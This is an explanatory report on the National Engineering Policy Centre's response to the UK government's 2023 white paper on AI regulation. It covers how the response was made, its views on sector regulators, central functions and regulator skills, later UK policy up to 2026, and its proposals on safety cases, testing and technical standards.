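# The Royal Academy of Engineering's response to the UK's 2023 white paper on AI regulation

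## The white paper and how the engineers' response was made

On 29 March 2023 the UK government published a white paper, a policy document that sets out proposals for comment, on regulating artificial intelligence (AI). The government proposed that existing regulators, such as those for medicines, data protection and financial services, oversee AI in their own fields under five common principles, and it put 33 questions to the public. The National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC), a partnership of 43 professional engineering organisations led by the Royal Academy of Engineering, was one of the bodies that replied. It supported the general approach and asked for evidence that AI systems are safe, standards that firms and regulators can use in practice, and regulators with enough staff and training to do the work.

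### What the government proposed

Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented to Parliament the UK government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). It followed a policy paper of July 2022, on which more than 130 organisations and individuals had commented. Businesses had complained of a patchwork of rules, and the white paper illustrates the problem with a hypothetical insurer that wants to set premiums with an algorithm. Data protection law, equality law, consumer law and the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 may all apply, but the insurer has little help in working out how they fit together.

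The government declined to write a legal definition of AI because it thought rigid definitions would quickly become outdated. Instead, it described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy. Adaptivity means that a system learns from data, once or continually, and works by finding patterns that people often cannot see, which makes its results hard to explain. Autonomy means that some systems make decisions without a human's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. Regulators could refine this description for their own fields.

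The white paper proposed regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The government would not label a whole sector or technique as high risk. For example, AI that detects superficial scratches on machinery can be low risk even in critical infrastructure, and a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothes shop does not need to be regulated like a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. Regulators should also consider the benefits lost when AI is not used.

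Five principles, which build on those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, would hold the system together:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life, and organisations should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- Transparency and explainability: people should have suitable information about how, when and why an AI system is in use, and should be able to understand its decisions to a degree that fits the risk.
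- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: organisations should oversee the supply and use of AI, with clear lines of accountability.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to contest a harmful decision or outcome.

The principles would have no legal force at first. Regulators would apply them through guidance and their existing powers, and the government expected to give regulators a legal duty to have due regard to them later, if monitoring showed this was needed. The initial approach would create no new rights or routes to a remedy. The government would handle central functions such as risk assessment and horizon scanning. It did not plan to create a new AI regulator, because it thought one would cause confusion and probably conflict with the work of existing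 expert regulators. Ministers also thought it was too early to act specifically on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

The government admitted that existing regulators could not cover everything, and gave self-driving vehicles as an example. Road safety law works by licensing human drivers, and regulators alone could not adapt it to vehicles without them. The engineers had been studying machines of this kind for several years.

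### The engineers and their earlier work

The Royal Academy of Engineering is a charity with a fellowship of engineers. The organisations in the National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC) together represent about 450,000 engineers, and the centre exists to give policymakers a single route to the profession's advice.

In the Royal Academy of Engineering's first comment on the white paper, Nick Jennings, chair of the Academy's Engineering Policy Centre Committee, welcomed the five principles and said that they were in line with the NEPC's own work. His one request was that investment in AI regulation, including a regulatory sandbox (a scheme in which regulators help firms to bring new products to market), should be proportionate to AI's potential value, though he did not propose a sum. He cited the white paper's figure of £3.7 billion as a measure of AI's impact. That figure is an estimate for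 the AI sector, so it leaves out what hospitals or railways gain from using AI, and it is a poor guide to what regulation ought to cost.

He had also chaired the working group of the project that supplied much of the response. Since 2019 the National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC) had been examining the safety and ethics of autonomous systems, which decide and act for themselves in complex surroundings. Its first briefing appeared in August 2020. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Engineering Policy Centre identifies challenges for the development of autonomous systems* records that the NEPC consulted engineers, regulators, policymakers and members of the public, and grouped the difficulties under six headings: technical assurance, professional responsibility, regulation, oversight, public acceptance and ethics. The NEPC then studied particular sectors. *The journey to an autonomous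 transport system* drew on a roundtable about road, air, sea and rail, and *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023) drew on staff interviews with experts about hospitals, GP surgeries and personal devices.

The response draws heavily on a workshop held on 28 April 2022, which the National Engineering Policy Centre wrote up in *Autonomous systems* (2023). Regulators for workplace safety, nuclear power and shipping met standards bodies, firms and academics to discuss technical standards, the agreed documents that set requirements or methods for a product or process. The participants agreed that regulators and developers lacked the time and resources to learn about standards, and that regulators could not keep up with the technology. The response repeats these findings and the workshop's four calls to action almost word for word. The write-up came out in the same month as the white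 paper, but the workshop took place eleven months earlier and was about autonomous systems, so it is indirect evidence of whether regulators were ready for chatbots in mid-2023.

The Royal Academy of Engineering lists three further inputs on its website: comments from its Fellows, other consultation responses, and joint roundtables with BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. It is hard to tell how much the Fellows contributed. The response mentions one unnamed Fellow, whose conversations with regulators inform the answer on the proposed legal duty. The roundtables are easier to trace because BCS published an account of each.

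### The two roundtables

BCS is the professional body for computing in the UK. In June 2023 it held two discussions with the Office for AI, the government unit running the consultation.

The discussion on safety took place online on 5 June. BCS's *AI Regulation* lists 17 people: eight university academics, four members of the NEPC's working group on autonomous systems, two people from BCS, one from the Academy and two officials from the Office for AI. Nobody on the list came from a regulator or a company that builds large language models.

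The participants disagreed about how much the government should decide before handing the matter to regulators. Austin Tate of the University of Edinburgh wanted more thought at the level of national policy, particularly about keeping humans in command of AI decisions. Adam Leon Smith of BCS was closer to the white paper's position. He would regulate AI systems in the context of their use, and would rely on AI in a safety-critical setting only where it made the overall system safer. Carolyn Ten Holter of the University of Oxford thought that certifying engineers and developers would help the industry improve, but Ibrahim Habli of the University of York warned that a certificate does not always mean competence. Habli also saw no need for more principles and asked for practical guidance from professional bodies. The participants agreed that "safety" needed a more specific meaning, and found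 "robustness", a term in the government's own principles, unhelpful.

The National Engineering Policy Centre's response, *Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI)*, changed or omitted some of these points. The NEPC reported that contributors saw accreditation as a way to ensure competence, but left out Habli's doubt and the complaint about "robustness". It introduced its passage on human control as a point "not addressed at the NEPC roundtable", although human oversight is first in BCS's list of key points and Tate had argued for it at some length. The NEPC also credited the roundtable with the idea of publishing safety cases, which are written demonstrations of a system's hazards and how its makers control them. BCS's account doesn't mention this idea. Both documents condense a longer conversation, so a phrase such as "contributors noted" in the response is best read as the view of one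 or more people present, not as a finding of the group.

The other discussion was about what the principles could do for marginalised and disadvantaged communities. According to BCS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) regulation* (2023), 14 people took part, many of them from networks for disabled, neurodivergent, Black, LGBTQIA+ or women technologists. The participants included Brittany Hsieh, a policy adviser at the Academy, and an Office for AI official observed.

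Most of what the response says about fairness came from this meeting, which also led the NEPC to go further than the white paper. The government's fairness principle lists what AI systems should not do, whereas the NEPC wanted them to work actively against marginalisation and wanted disadvantaged people to help design them. Marc Goblot, the founder of Tech For Disability, had made that case for disabled people, and the NEPC extended it to disadvantaged people in general. Its call for communities to be able to "push back" follows a remark by Kavita Kapoor, chair of BCS's Pride group. Elsa Zekeng, a scientist and entrepreneur, had pointed out that clinical trials often exclude marginalised communities, and had cited a skin cancer test that failed on Black and ethnic minority patients because of a lack of data. Her points led the NEPC to request guidelines on inclusive data collection. The recommendation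 to monitor and document algorithmic unfairness came from Hsieh, the Academy's own adviser.

The NEPC changed one of Smith's technical claims in its response. Smith had described a trade-off in which a model that must perform well across many different groups loses some accuracy for the "so-called average person", and he expected no solution within about five years. The NEPC instead wrote that scaling up a single machine learning model "will inevitably reduce its effectiveness for individuals". This is a different and much stronger claim, and the NEPC offered no evidence for it.

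The engineers added two cautions of their own. They conceded in a footnote that co-creation is unlikely to be possible in every case, giving self-driving vehicles as an example. The roundtable had talked about malicious actors who exploit young people, and the NEPC insisted that "AI safety" should also cover physical harm and death.

The fairness passages rest on testimony from people who know the communities concerned. A regulator can learn from such testimony which harms to look for, but not how common they are. The testimony was also not new to the government. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation: government response*, officials thank BCS as a partner in the government's 19 roundtables, which reached 278 people, and list co-creation with marginalised communities among the suggestions they heard. When the same idea appears in both responses, it may well come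 from the same piece of evidence.

### Terms, scope and date

Before giving its answers, the NEPC explained how it used the terms automation, autonomy, AI and machine learning. It described the first three as closely linked. In transport, "autonomy" usually refers to physical machines that navigate or act independently, but the same techniques can be used in systems that only advise a human expert. AI is the broader family of technologies that to some degree mimic human intelligence or decision-making. Most autonomous systems use AI to some extent, but many AI systems are not autonomous. Machine learning refers to models and systems that learn from datasets and change how they operate as a result.

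The NEPC also distinguished between systems that keep learning from new data and "locked" systems that run on fixed algorithms. This mattered to the NEPC because of determinism. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can test it and trust the result to hold. A non-deterministic system may behave unexpectedly, so it is much harder to check against its specification. The two distinctions match less closely than the NEPC's wording suggests. A large language model with fixed parameters is locked, but it normally chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time.

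The NEPC also relied on these definitions to justify commenting on AI regulation. It acknowledged that its project had been about autonomous systems rather than AI as such, but reasoned that the lessons apply because most autonomous systems use AI. This reasoning supports advice about AI in vehicles, ships and hospital equipment, but gives weaker support to advice about AI that writes text or scores loan applications, because much AI is not part of an autonomous system.

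The engineers' background shows in their answers. On whether organisations should have to disclose their use of AI, they gave the example of a self-driving car's perception system. A label would tell the passenger that the car used AI but not how the AI might fail, and the regulator would already have considered the AI when assessing the vehicle. On how to give consumers confidence, much of the answer covers the needs of patients, the public, clinical staff, hospital administrators and developers in turn. These were sensible priorities for a body whose members worry about machines that can kill people, but they meant the response said little about large language models, which dominated public debate about AI in 2023. It mentions them once, to say that reliable watermarks on their output would help a clinician or a regulator to be cautious.

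The same pattern appears in the choice of questions.

| Subject | Questions asked | Questions the NEPC answered |
|---|---|---|
| The five principles | 1–6 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| Duty to have due regard | 7–8 | 7, 8 |
| Central functions | 9–14, with 12.1 and 13.1 | 9–12, 12.1, 13 |
| Monitoring and overall balance | 15–18 | none |
| Regulators' capabilities | 19–20 | 20 |
| Tools for trustworthy AI | 21 | 21 |
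| Overall approach | 22 | 22 |
| Legal responsibility | L1–L3 | L1 |
| Foundation models | F1–F3 | none |
| Sandboxes and testbeds | S1–S4 | none |

The NEPC gave 16 answers in all. The government's total of 33 questions excludes sub-questions 12.1 and 13.1, so the NEPC answered 15 of the 33 plus one sub-question. Two of the questions it skipped were meant for others, question 19 for regulators and L3 for businesses. Its silence on sandboxes is more surprising, given that Jennings had singled them out in March.

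The date of the response is uncertain. The consultation closed at 11:45pm on 21 June 2023, according to the UK government's *AI regulation* (2023), though officials went on talking to interested parties afterwards. The response carries no submission date, but it cites the roundtable of 5 June and describes an international standard as due in late 2023, so it was written between those two points. The Royal Academy of Engineering lists it under February 2024, when the government published its reply to the consultation. That is evidently when the web entry appeared, because the Academy lists under the same month some evidence it had sent to a House of Lords committee in September 2023. The entry's words "in March" can only refer to the white paper, since the response cites a meeting in June 2023 and so cannot date from that March.

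The government's list of respondents names only those who used the online survey, and neither the NEPC nor the Academy is among them. Officials also analysed 150 submissions sent by email, but the government did not publish the senders' names.

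## Sector regulators and central coordination

The white paper's plan could only work if existing regulators applied the five principles, applied them in compatible ways and employed people who understood AI. The government proposed a legal duty to meet the first condition, a set of central functions to meet the second and, as one option, a shared pool of experts to meet the third. The Academy attached caveats to all three proposals because it thought regulators lacked knowledge and time more than they lacked instructions.

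### The duty to have due regard

The UK government's proposed duty to have due regard to the five principles was a light obligation. A regulator would have to show that it had taken account of the principles, but it could still decide that one of them required no action in its field. Ministers planned to introduce the duty only if it proved necessary, and then only "when parliamentary time allows". Some businesses and regulators doubted that voluntary principles would have the desired effect. Some regulators also said they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles.

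The National Engineering Policy Centre gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. When asked whether a duty would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates (question 7), it relied on one Fellow's conversations with a wide range of regulators, especially the Health and Safety Executive, which oversees safety at work. These conversations showed a clear need for guidance on AI. It concluded that regulators would probably adopt the principles, or at least be open to their influence, whatever the law required, and that a duty "may not make much difference in practice". It added that duties about principles are hard to carry out without guidance for each field, which regulators would have to write. But when asked whether some other law would work better (question 8), it began by saying that a flexible duty could help strengthen implementation of the principles. It did not suggest another law,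 and went on to list obstacles that legislation would not remove.

The two statements are compatible if regulators differ. A duty adds little for a regulator that wants to act on AI and already has broad powers. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces law covering almost any risk at work, may well be one. A duty could matter more to a regulator that doubts its own authority. The NEPC did not draw this distinction, and one Fellow's conversations can't show how many regulators are in each position. Two regulators did express such doubts, telling the consultation that the scope of their remits and powers over AI was unclear. Even they would have gained only a clearer mandate, because a duty to consider principles brings no new powers to investigate or punish.

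Over half of those who answered question 7 supported the duty, according to the UK government's response of February 2024. Nearly a quarter said regulators would need more resources and skills to carry it out, which was also the NEPC's main concern. Around a third wanted further, targeted legislation, and many of them suggested wider powers for regulators. Others thought rushing the duty's introduction could disrupt regulation and innovation. The people and organisations that responded chose to do so, so these figures are a better guide to the range of arguments than to the balance of opinion.

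The government deferred the duty to see how regulators managed without it, though it still expected to introduce one eventually. It published initial guidance for regulators on the same day and asked 14 bodies, including the Health and Safety Executive and the regulators for medicines, nuclear power and financial services, to publish their strategic approach to AI by 30 April 2024. Each was to set out the steps it was taking, the AI risks in its field, how its current skills compared with those it needed, and its plans for the next 12 months. The regulators' updates appeared that spring.

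Issuing guidance first and legislating later, if at all, fits the Fellow's view, but it was also the white paper's original plan, so it does not show that the engineers persuaded the government. The government cited the competition authority's review of foundation models and the data protection regulator's new guidance on fairness as evidence that regulators would act without a duty. It also cited the medicines regulator's programme on AI in medical devices, but that began in 2021, before the principles existed. The first two examples come from regulators with long involvement in digital markets and data, so they are weak evidence of what a smaller regulator with no AI specialists would do.

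### Obstacles that a duty would not remove

The National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC) listed the speed of AI development as the first obstacle. AI changes so quickly that regulators struggle to understand it well enough to judge whether a company has complied with the rules, and they compete with industry for the few people who understand it that well. Products also increasingly cross the boundaries between sectors. For example, a robot that carries medicines around a hospital could concern the regulators of medical devices, workplace safety and personal data. The NEPC warned that a mismatch between products and regulators can delay products, make them less safe or lead to inconsistent rules.

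The Academy also noted that many regulators now try to engage early with companies and agree solutions with them, but that their staff have little time to learn about technical standards, according to the April 2022 workshop. Without that knowledge, they lack the confidence to rely on standards. Different standards bodies also use inconsistent or overly complex language, so two readers may interpret the same requirement differently.

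The workshop was about autonomous systems, but the government's findings support the NEPC's list for AI more generally. Its research for the white paper found that many but not all regulators had gaps in their technical knowledge of AI, their use of standards and their understanding of how one product can fall under several sets of rules. In the consultation, over a quarter of the regulators that answered question 19 asked for more technical expertise, and some said that they struggled to compete with the private sector for staff. Others described advanced work on AI. The shortage therefore varied between regulators, and the NEPC's statement that "regulators lack understanding of AI" was too sweeping.

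The NEPC's main remedy was short professional courses on AI, machine learning and autonomous systems, and on the standards that apply to them. The Institute for Regulators, then a new professional body, could design these with the NEPC's member organisations and also help make the language of standards more consistent. The idea was practical, since the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a research programme at the University of York, had already run a course for the regulators of shipping, medicines and vehicle approval. The NEPC did not report whether that course had changed how those regulators worked. The proposal would also give work to the NEPC's own members, which have the expertise but would have an interest in the result.

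Courses help a regulator's existing staff but do not stop companies from hiring them away. The NEPC had named competition with industry as a problem but did not discuss pay.

### The central functions

The government's second proposal was to do some work once, at the centre, instead of leaving each regulator to do it separately. Box 3.1 of the UK government's white paper lists seven functions:

- Monitoring and evaluation: gathering data on whether the framework as a whole controls risks and supports innovation.
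- Coherent implementation: writing guidance for regulators, and finding conflicts in how they interpret the principles.
- Risk assessment: keeping a register of AI risks across the economy, and finding risks that no regulator covers.
- Support for innovators: helping companies through the rules, including by means of sandboxes.
- Education and awareness: giving guidance to businesses and the public.
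- Horizon scanning: watching for new developments in AI.
- International interoperability: checking how well the UK's approach fits with those of other countries.

The government would perform the central functions itself at first, with help from regulators and others, and would later consider whether an independent body could perform them better. It did not want the central team to duplicate regulators' work or undermine their independence.

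The National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC) thought that centralised functions were "likely to be helpful but they will not be sufficient". AI has so many uses that each regulator would still have substantial work to do, including guidance on how much risk is acceptable and what evidence a company must produce before it can use a system. For example, a central risk register might record that camera-based systems can misread objects in fog. Every regulator could use that information, but each would still have to decide how often a system may make the mistake. In its answer on fail-safe design, the NEPC observed that the safety requirements for a self-driving car on a public road may differ from those for a robot in a nuclear facility. The two differ in who is at risk, what the consequences of an error are, and how the machine can be stopped. Their regulators might also want different kinds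 of proof, such as a safety case or a record of trials.

This is consistent with the white paper, which also left such decisions to regulators. The NEPC's point was about workload. A well-run central team would save each regulator some fact-finding, but regulators with few specialists would still have to make just as many decisions.

When asked which existing organisations could deliver the functions, the NEPC pointed to the NHS. It had noticed that developers wanted a central guide to the UK's rules, and it recommended something like the AI Multi-Agency Advisory Service, through which several health regulators jointly advise people who develop or use AI in healthcare. The NEPC described this service as still being set up, but it had already been renamed the AI and Digital Regulations Service and, according to the white paper, was widely available. The service is a good model for helping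 innovators and educating businesses, but a poor one for assessing risk across the economy or judging whether the framework works, because those tasks require an overall view that an advice service for one sector doesn't have.

The NEPC also wanted the government to involve local authorities. It gave the example of Integrated Care Systems, the local partnerships that plan health services in England, which might use AI to pursue their own health equity goals and could contribute to horizon scanning.

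Nearly all respondents to the consultation agreed that central delivery of the functions would help, but they agreed less on who should deliver them. Around a quarter favoured the government for one or more functions, about a third named regulators, and over a quarter thought research institutes and think tanks could help. Some wanted the functions to have a basis in law or to sit within an independent body.

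By February 2024 the UK government had recruited a team with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law to monitor AI risks across sectors. Officials still planned to consult on the risk register and on how to evaluate the framework, and to review gaps in regulators' powers. They also promised to set up a steering committee of government representatives and key regulators by spring 2024 to share knowledge and coordinate their work on AI.

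The government also funded a pilot advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, which was close to what the NEPC had asked for. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of regulators, would run it. The government named participating regulators that cover communications, competition, financial services and data protection. They could advise a company on a new lending algorithm, but a company developing a surgical robot or a self-steering ship, the sort of product the NEPC had mostly written about, would also need advice from other regulators.

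### The expert pool and the £10 million fund

The white paper offered two options for regulators that lacked expertise. One was a common pool of experts who would establish good practice and make it easier for regulators to work together. The other was to support collaboration between regulators so that they could share their existing skills. Question 20 was only about whether the pool would be the "most effective" way to fill the gaps.

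Asked about a pool, the National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC) did not say yes or no, but wrote about the value of collaboration between regulators, researchers, professional bodies, standards developers, insurers and lawyers. Organisations often have only a few people who understand autonomous systems, and better connections between organisations would make the most of these scarce skills. Contact across sectors could also help people see where the same principles apply in different countries. The NEPC suggested mapping the organisations involved to find which groups could best fill the gaps, and thought it vital to include the people who would use the systems. Its answer was closer to the white paper's second option than to the pool.

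A pool gives a small regulator access to specialists it could not afford to hire, but they may know little about trains or medicines, and the pool might recruit them from other regulators. In a network, specialists stay with their own regulators and keep their knowledge of the sector, but they can help others only when their employers let them. The NEPC recognised part of this difficulty, noting that "there is no mandate for cross-sector collaboration between regulators". It proposed that the Better Regulation Executive, the government unit responsible for regulatory policy, work with the UK Regulators Network, an association of regulators, to encourage collaboration and build a community around shared problems.

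If regulators don't cooperate because their remits don't require it, encouragement is a mild remedy. A legal duty to cooperate on AI would address the cause directly. Question 8 invited proposals of that kind, but the NEPC made none.

Over three quarters of respondents agreed with the pool, although many wanted it to include people who knew particular sectors and civil society as well as technical experts. Some thought a pool would not be enough and that regulators should build up their own staff first. The government sided with them, and in February 2024 it announced £10 million to develop regulators' skills and tools and said it would design a better way to deliver the money than the central pool. Regulators had told officials that they needed tools and skills specific to their own fields, and that any support should respect their independence. The fund would pay for research and practical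 tools, sometimes shared between regulators, and was meant particularly for those with less experience of AI.

The NEPC thought central functions insufficient because much of the necessary knowledge is specific to a particular field, and the regulators objected to a pool for a similar reason. The fund only partly met the engineers' concerns. An equal split between the 14 bodies that had to publish their plans would have given each about £700,000, and the government had not limited the fund to those bodies. By comparison, the same set of announcements included £80 million for nine AI research hubs. Money for research projects also does not pay an engineer's salary for ten years. On that problem, the government said only that it was exploring more flexible pay for regulators' specialists, in addition to existing secondments. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, also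 agreed to improve regulators' links with the AI researchers it supports.

### Legislation since 2024

The government announced the fund, the steering committee and the risk register in its February 2024 response, five months before the July general election that brought Labour to power. The response also proposed future binding requirements on the few developers of the most capable models, because regulators that each oversee one sector may have difficulty with a general-purpose model that companies use in many sectors. It gave no date, and promised to legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". Labour's election manifesto went further and promised binding regulation of these developers.

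By December 2026 the UK had passed no dedicated AI law, and regulators still had no duty to have due regard to the principles. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement first and hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to establish common standards.

Ministers' case against a new AI law has changed since the white paper. In 2023 they said it was too early to legislate and that rigid rules could hold back innovation. In autumn 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Narayan argued that copyright law, along with a lack of energy and data centres, already prevented anyone from building superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities)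 in the UK. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law does not forbid such training.

Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, made a more practical argument on 6 December 2026, when he said that removing the risks of AI was "not as easy" as passing a domestic law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that he also feared stricter rules would make it harder for Britain to use the leading American systems, and that he rejected compulsory outside testing of models before release. His description of British oversight as sector-based fits the 2023 white paper, and it means that oversight still depends on the regulators whose capacity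 worried the Academy.

The government has nevertheless sought new powers to regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, which it proposed adding to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October 2026, according to Smith (2026), *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Ministers would have broad discretion to inspect the companies and test their platforms. The clause is consistent with Reynolds's position, because a power to test is weaker than a rule that every model must pass a test before release. But it is aimed at AI companies, and would do little to help a hospital inspector or a railway regulator judge an AI product.

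### The AI Growth Lab

A more recent proposal would affect sector regulators directly. From 21 October 2025 to 7 January 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) sought evidence on an economy-wide sandbox. The white paper had preferred a sandbox that gave companies tailored advice on the rules, starting with one sector. The Growth Lab would go further by changing selected rules for AI products that current regulation holds back, with safeguards and careful monitoring.

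The Academy submitted its own response in January 2026. Its web page *Engineering Responsible AI* describes the contributors as experts from research and industry, drawn from its Fellows and award holders. They included leaders in machine learning, robotics and autonomous systems, safety and assurance, and computational science and engineering. This gave the Academy direct advice on machine learning as well as on the autonomous systems that dominated the 2023 response. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional society with over 158,000 members, sent a separate response that supported the overall proposal.

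The Lab would be a practical test of the engineers' concern about capacity. Before a regulator can safely relax a rule, its staff must know which hazard the rule controls and what other evidence would show that the hazard is under control. The NEPC had said that no central body could make these judgements for regulators. In June 2026 the Lab was still a proposal. When asked in Parliament whether the government would publish a response to the evidence, Narayan replied that the evidence would inform further policy development, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that reproduces parliamentary records.

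## Evidence of safety, assurance and technical standards

A regulator needs evidence to decide whether an AI product is safe enough, and most of that evidence has to come from the company that made the product. Assurance is the work of producing and checking it. Many of the most specific proposals in the response were about what the evidence should contain and who should see it.

### Labels and explanations

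Question 1 of the consultation was whether organisations should have to make clear when they use AI. The National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC) thought this desirable, especially where people might want to challenge a decision, but "far from sufficient" to make AI trustworthy when lives depend on it. A label does not show how a system might fail, as the NEPC's example of the self-driving car illustrated. The NEPC also thought a rule about AI alone would be too narrow, because sometimes the important fact is that a computer made the decision. Someone whose benefit claim was rejected by a computer may have the same complaint whether the program learned from data or followed rules written by an official.

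When asked what else would help (question 2), the NEPC said that people should always be able to discover why an autonomous system acted as it did, and that companies should verify that the whole system meets its design specification. It treated these as almost the same thing, but a system can meet either requirement without meeting the other. Engineers might show in thousands of tests that a car brakes as specified and still be unable to explain why it once mistook a shadow for a child. An investigator might also be able to explain fully why an unreliable machine failed.

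Different people also need different kinds of evidence, such as technical detail for an accident investigator or a plain-language explanation for a passenger. In healthcare, the NEPC's earlier work found that the public tends to want something like a large clinical trial, while clinicians want to understand a system's decisions and hospital managers want to know that it shortens stays or lowers costs.

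Most respondents to the consultation agreed that disclosure would improve transparency. Some who disagreed thought, like the NEPC, that labels would be insufficient, and others feared a burden on low-risk uses. The UK government did not commit to a general labelling rule in its February 2024 response, but it decided to make its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard compulsory for central government departments. They would have to publish clear information about the algorithmic tools they use to support decisions. This is in line with the NEPC's point about algorithms, but applies only to the public sector. Officials also wanted to be sure that people could not easily get round watermarks.

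### Safety cases

The NEPC wanted developers to go much further than a label and write safety cases, each about the use of AI in one specific context. It gave no worked example, but a case for a self-driving shuttle bus might go like this:

1. The developer describes the bus and its conditions of use, such as a two-mile route in daylight at up to 20 miles per hour.
2. It lists the hazards, for example that the bus fails to detect a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van.
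3. It estimates how often each hazard could occur and how serious the harm would be.
4. It describes the controls, such as a second type of sensor and a lower speed beside parked vehicles.
5. It presents evidence that the controls work, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

A regulator can challenge any of these steps. If the operator later wants to run the bus at night, the developer has to revise the case, because the hazards and the evidence have changed.

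The NEPC argued that if companies published their safety cases, other developers could learn from them and the public could see how a company had dealt with the dangers. It recommended the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's work on machine learning as guidance for writing safety cases. It said this guidance was already influencing standards and regulation, but gave no example.

Commercial secrecy is the obstacle to publication. A good safety case explains how a product works and where it is weak, which companies in a competitive market have reason to keep to themselves. One contributor to the June 2023 roundtable suggested that public bodies should provide leadership, but the NEPC did not say what this would involve. A hospital or transport authority could, for instance, make publication a condition of its contracts, although that would not affect products that only private customers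 buy.

A company could also give its full safety case to a regulator and publish a summary. The NEPC did not propose this, but many respondents to question 2 thought that complex technical information should go to regulators and independent verifiers, not to the public. This would protect most secrets, but it would make the public dependent on the regulator's judgement. A safety case is an argument by a company that wants approval, so someone at the regulator would need enough knowledge and time to notice any hazard the company left out, and the NEPC had described a shortage of such expertise.

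### Models, systems and the limits of testing

The NEPC asked the government to distinguish between an AI model and an AI-enabled system. The model is the trained component, and the system is the model plus its interface, conditions of use and often a human decision-maker. In a self-driving car, the model might identify the objects in each camera image, while the system also includes the sensors, the brakes and the limits on where the car may drive.

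Engineers can judge a model by its accuracy, the share of its answers that are right, or by its mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between its predictions and the true values. The NEPC considered such measures inappropriate for a whole car or train. It favoured counting accidents and the people killed or seriously injured, and analysing what part the AI played.

A model's accuracy does not measure deaths and injuries, as a hypothetical example (not the NEPC's) shows. Suppose a driverless car's model processes 10 images a second and misreads 0.1% of them. In an hour, it processes 36,000 images and makes 36 errors. If the errors are scattered, each lasts a tenth of a second before the next image corrects it, and the car may not react at all. If all 36 come in a row, the car misreads the road for 3.6 seconds, during which it travels about 48 metres at 30 miles per hour.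 The model is 99.9% accurate in both cases.

One of the NEPC's examples blurs the distinction between a system and its model. The NEPC said that a system with a strong model will still perform badly if its display confuses the user or if it "is not trained on sufficiently inclusive data". Unlike the display, the training data shape the model itself. If the model works badly for a minority of patients, then the model is faulty, though a good average score can hide this.

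Casualty figures exist only once the cars are on the road, and serious accidents are rare enough that it might take years to learn whether a small fleet is safer than human drivers. A regulator that must approve a car before then has to rely on tests, and the NEPC warned that tests of non-deterministic systems cannot provide evidence for every possible outcome. Because the same input to such a system can lead to different outputs, engineers have to repeat each test and estimate a failure rate. By a common statistical rule, *n* independent tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. So 3,000 successful tests support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000, but only in conditions like those of the tests.

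A deterministic model avoids part of this problem because it always responds to a given image in the same way. But a car's camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, so engineers cannot test every input the model will receive. The number of possible inputs probably limits testing at least as much as the non-determinism that the NEPC emphasised.

When a system causes harm, it can be difficult to divide responsibility between people and the machine. The NEPC referred the government to Assuring Responsibility for Trusted Autonomous Systems, a publicly funded research project that was developing a method for tracing and allocating responsibility.

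### The five standards

The NEPC named five technical standards and guides that could turn the white paper's principles into practical requirements. Three come from IEEE, an international professional body for electrical and electronics engineers. The other two come from ISO and IEC, international standards organisations that publish jointly on AI. Organisations generally follow such documents voluntarily. An annex to the white paper had already listed three of the five as useful to regulators, and the NEPC added the other two, on fail-safe design and verification.

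IEEE 7001 sets out "measurable, testable levels of transparency" so that an assessor can judge a system objectively (IEEE, 2022). The NEPC liked it because it covers the needs of both experts, such as accident investigators, and ordinary users. It also applies beyond vehicles and robots. The OECD's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* gives medical diagnosis systems and chatbots as examples.

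IEEE 7009 provides methods and tools for developing fail-safe mechanisms (IEEE, 2024), which prevent a machine from hurting anyone when it breaks down. The NEPC considered these mechanisms essential because autonomous systems can fail when no human is there to take over. Each sector would have to adapt the standard because the safe response depends on the machine, and stopping is usually an option for a train but would make a drone fall.

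IEEE P2817 is a guide to verification, the process of checking that a system meets its specification. The NEPC listed five methods in the guide. Formal methods use mathematical proof, simulation shows how the system behaves in particular scenarios, and stochastic methods estimate how probable each behaviour is. Developers use real-world tests for higher-risk scenarios, and runtime verification checks that the system stays within predicted limits during operation. The methods complement each other. For an autonomous car, a proof can cover every case, but only in a mathematical description of the car, whereas a road test uses the real car but covers few cases. All of the methods can miss a mistake in the specification. If nobody specified that the car must recognise wheelchairs, it could pass every check and still hit a wheelchair user. IEEE still listed the guide as a draft in August 2026,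 although *Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Redfield, Mullins and colleagues, 2026) reported that it was "approaching completion" after six years.

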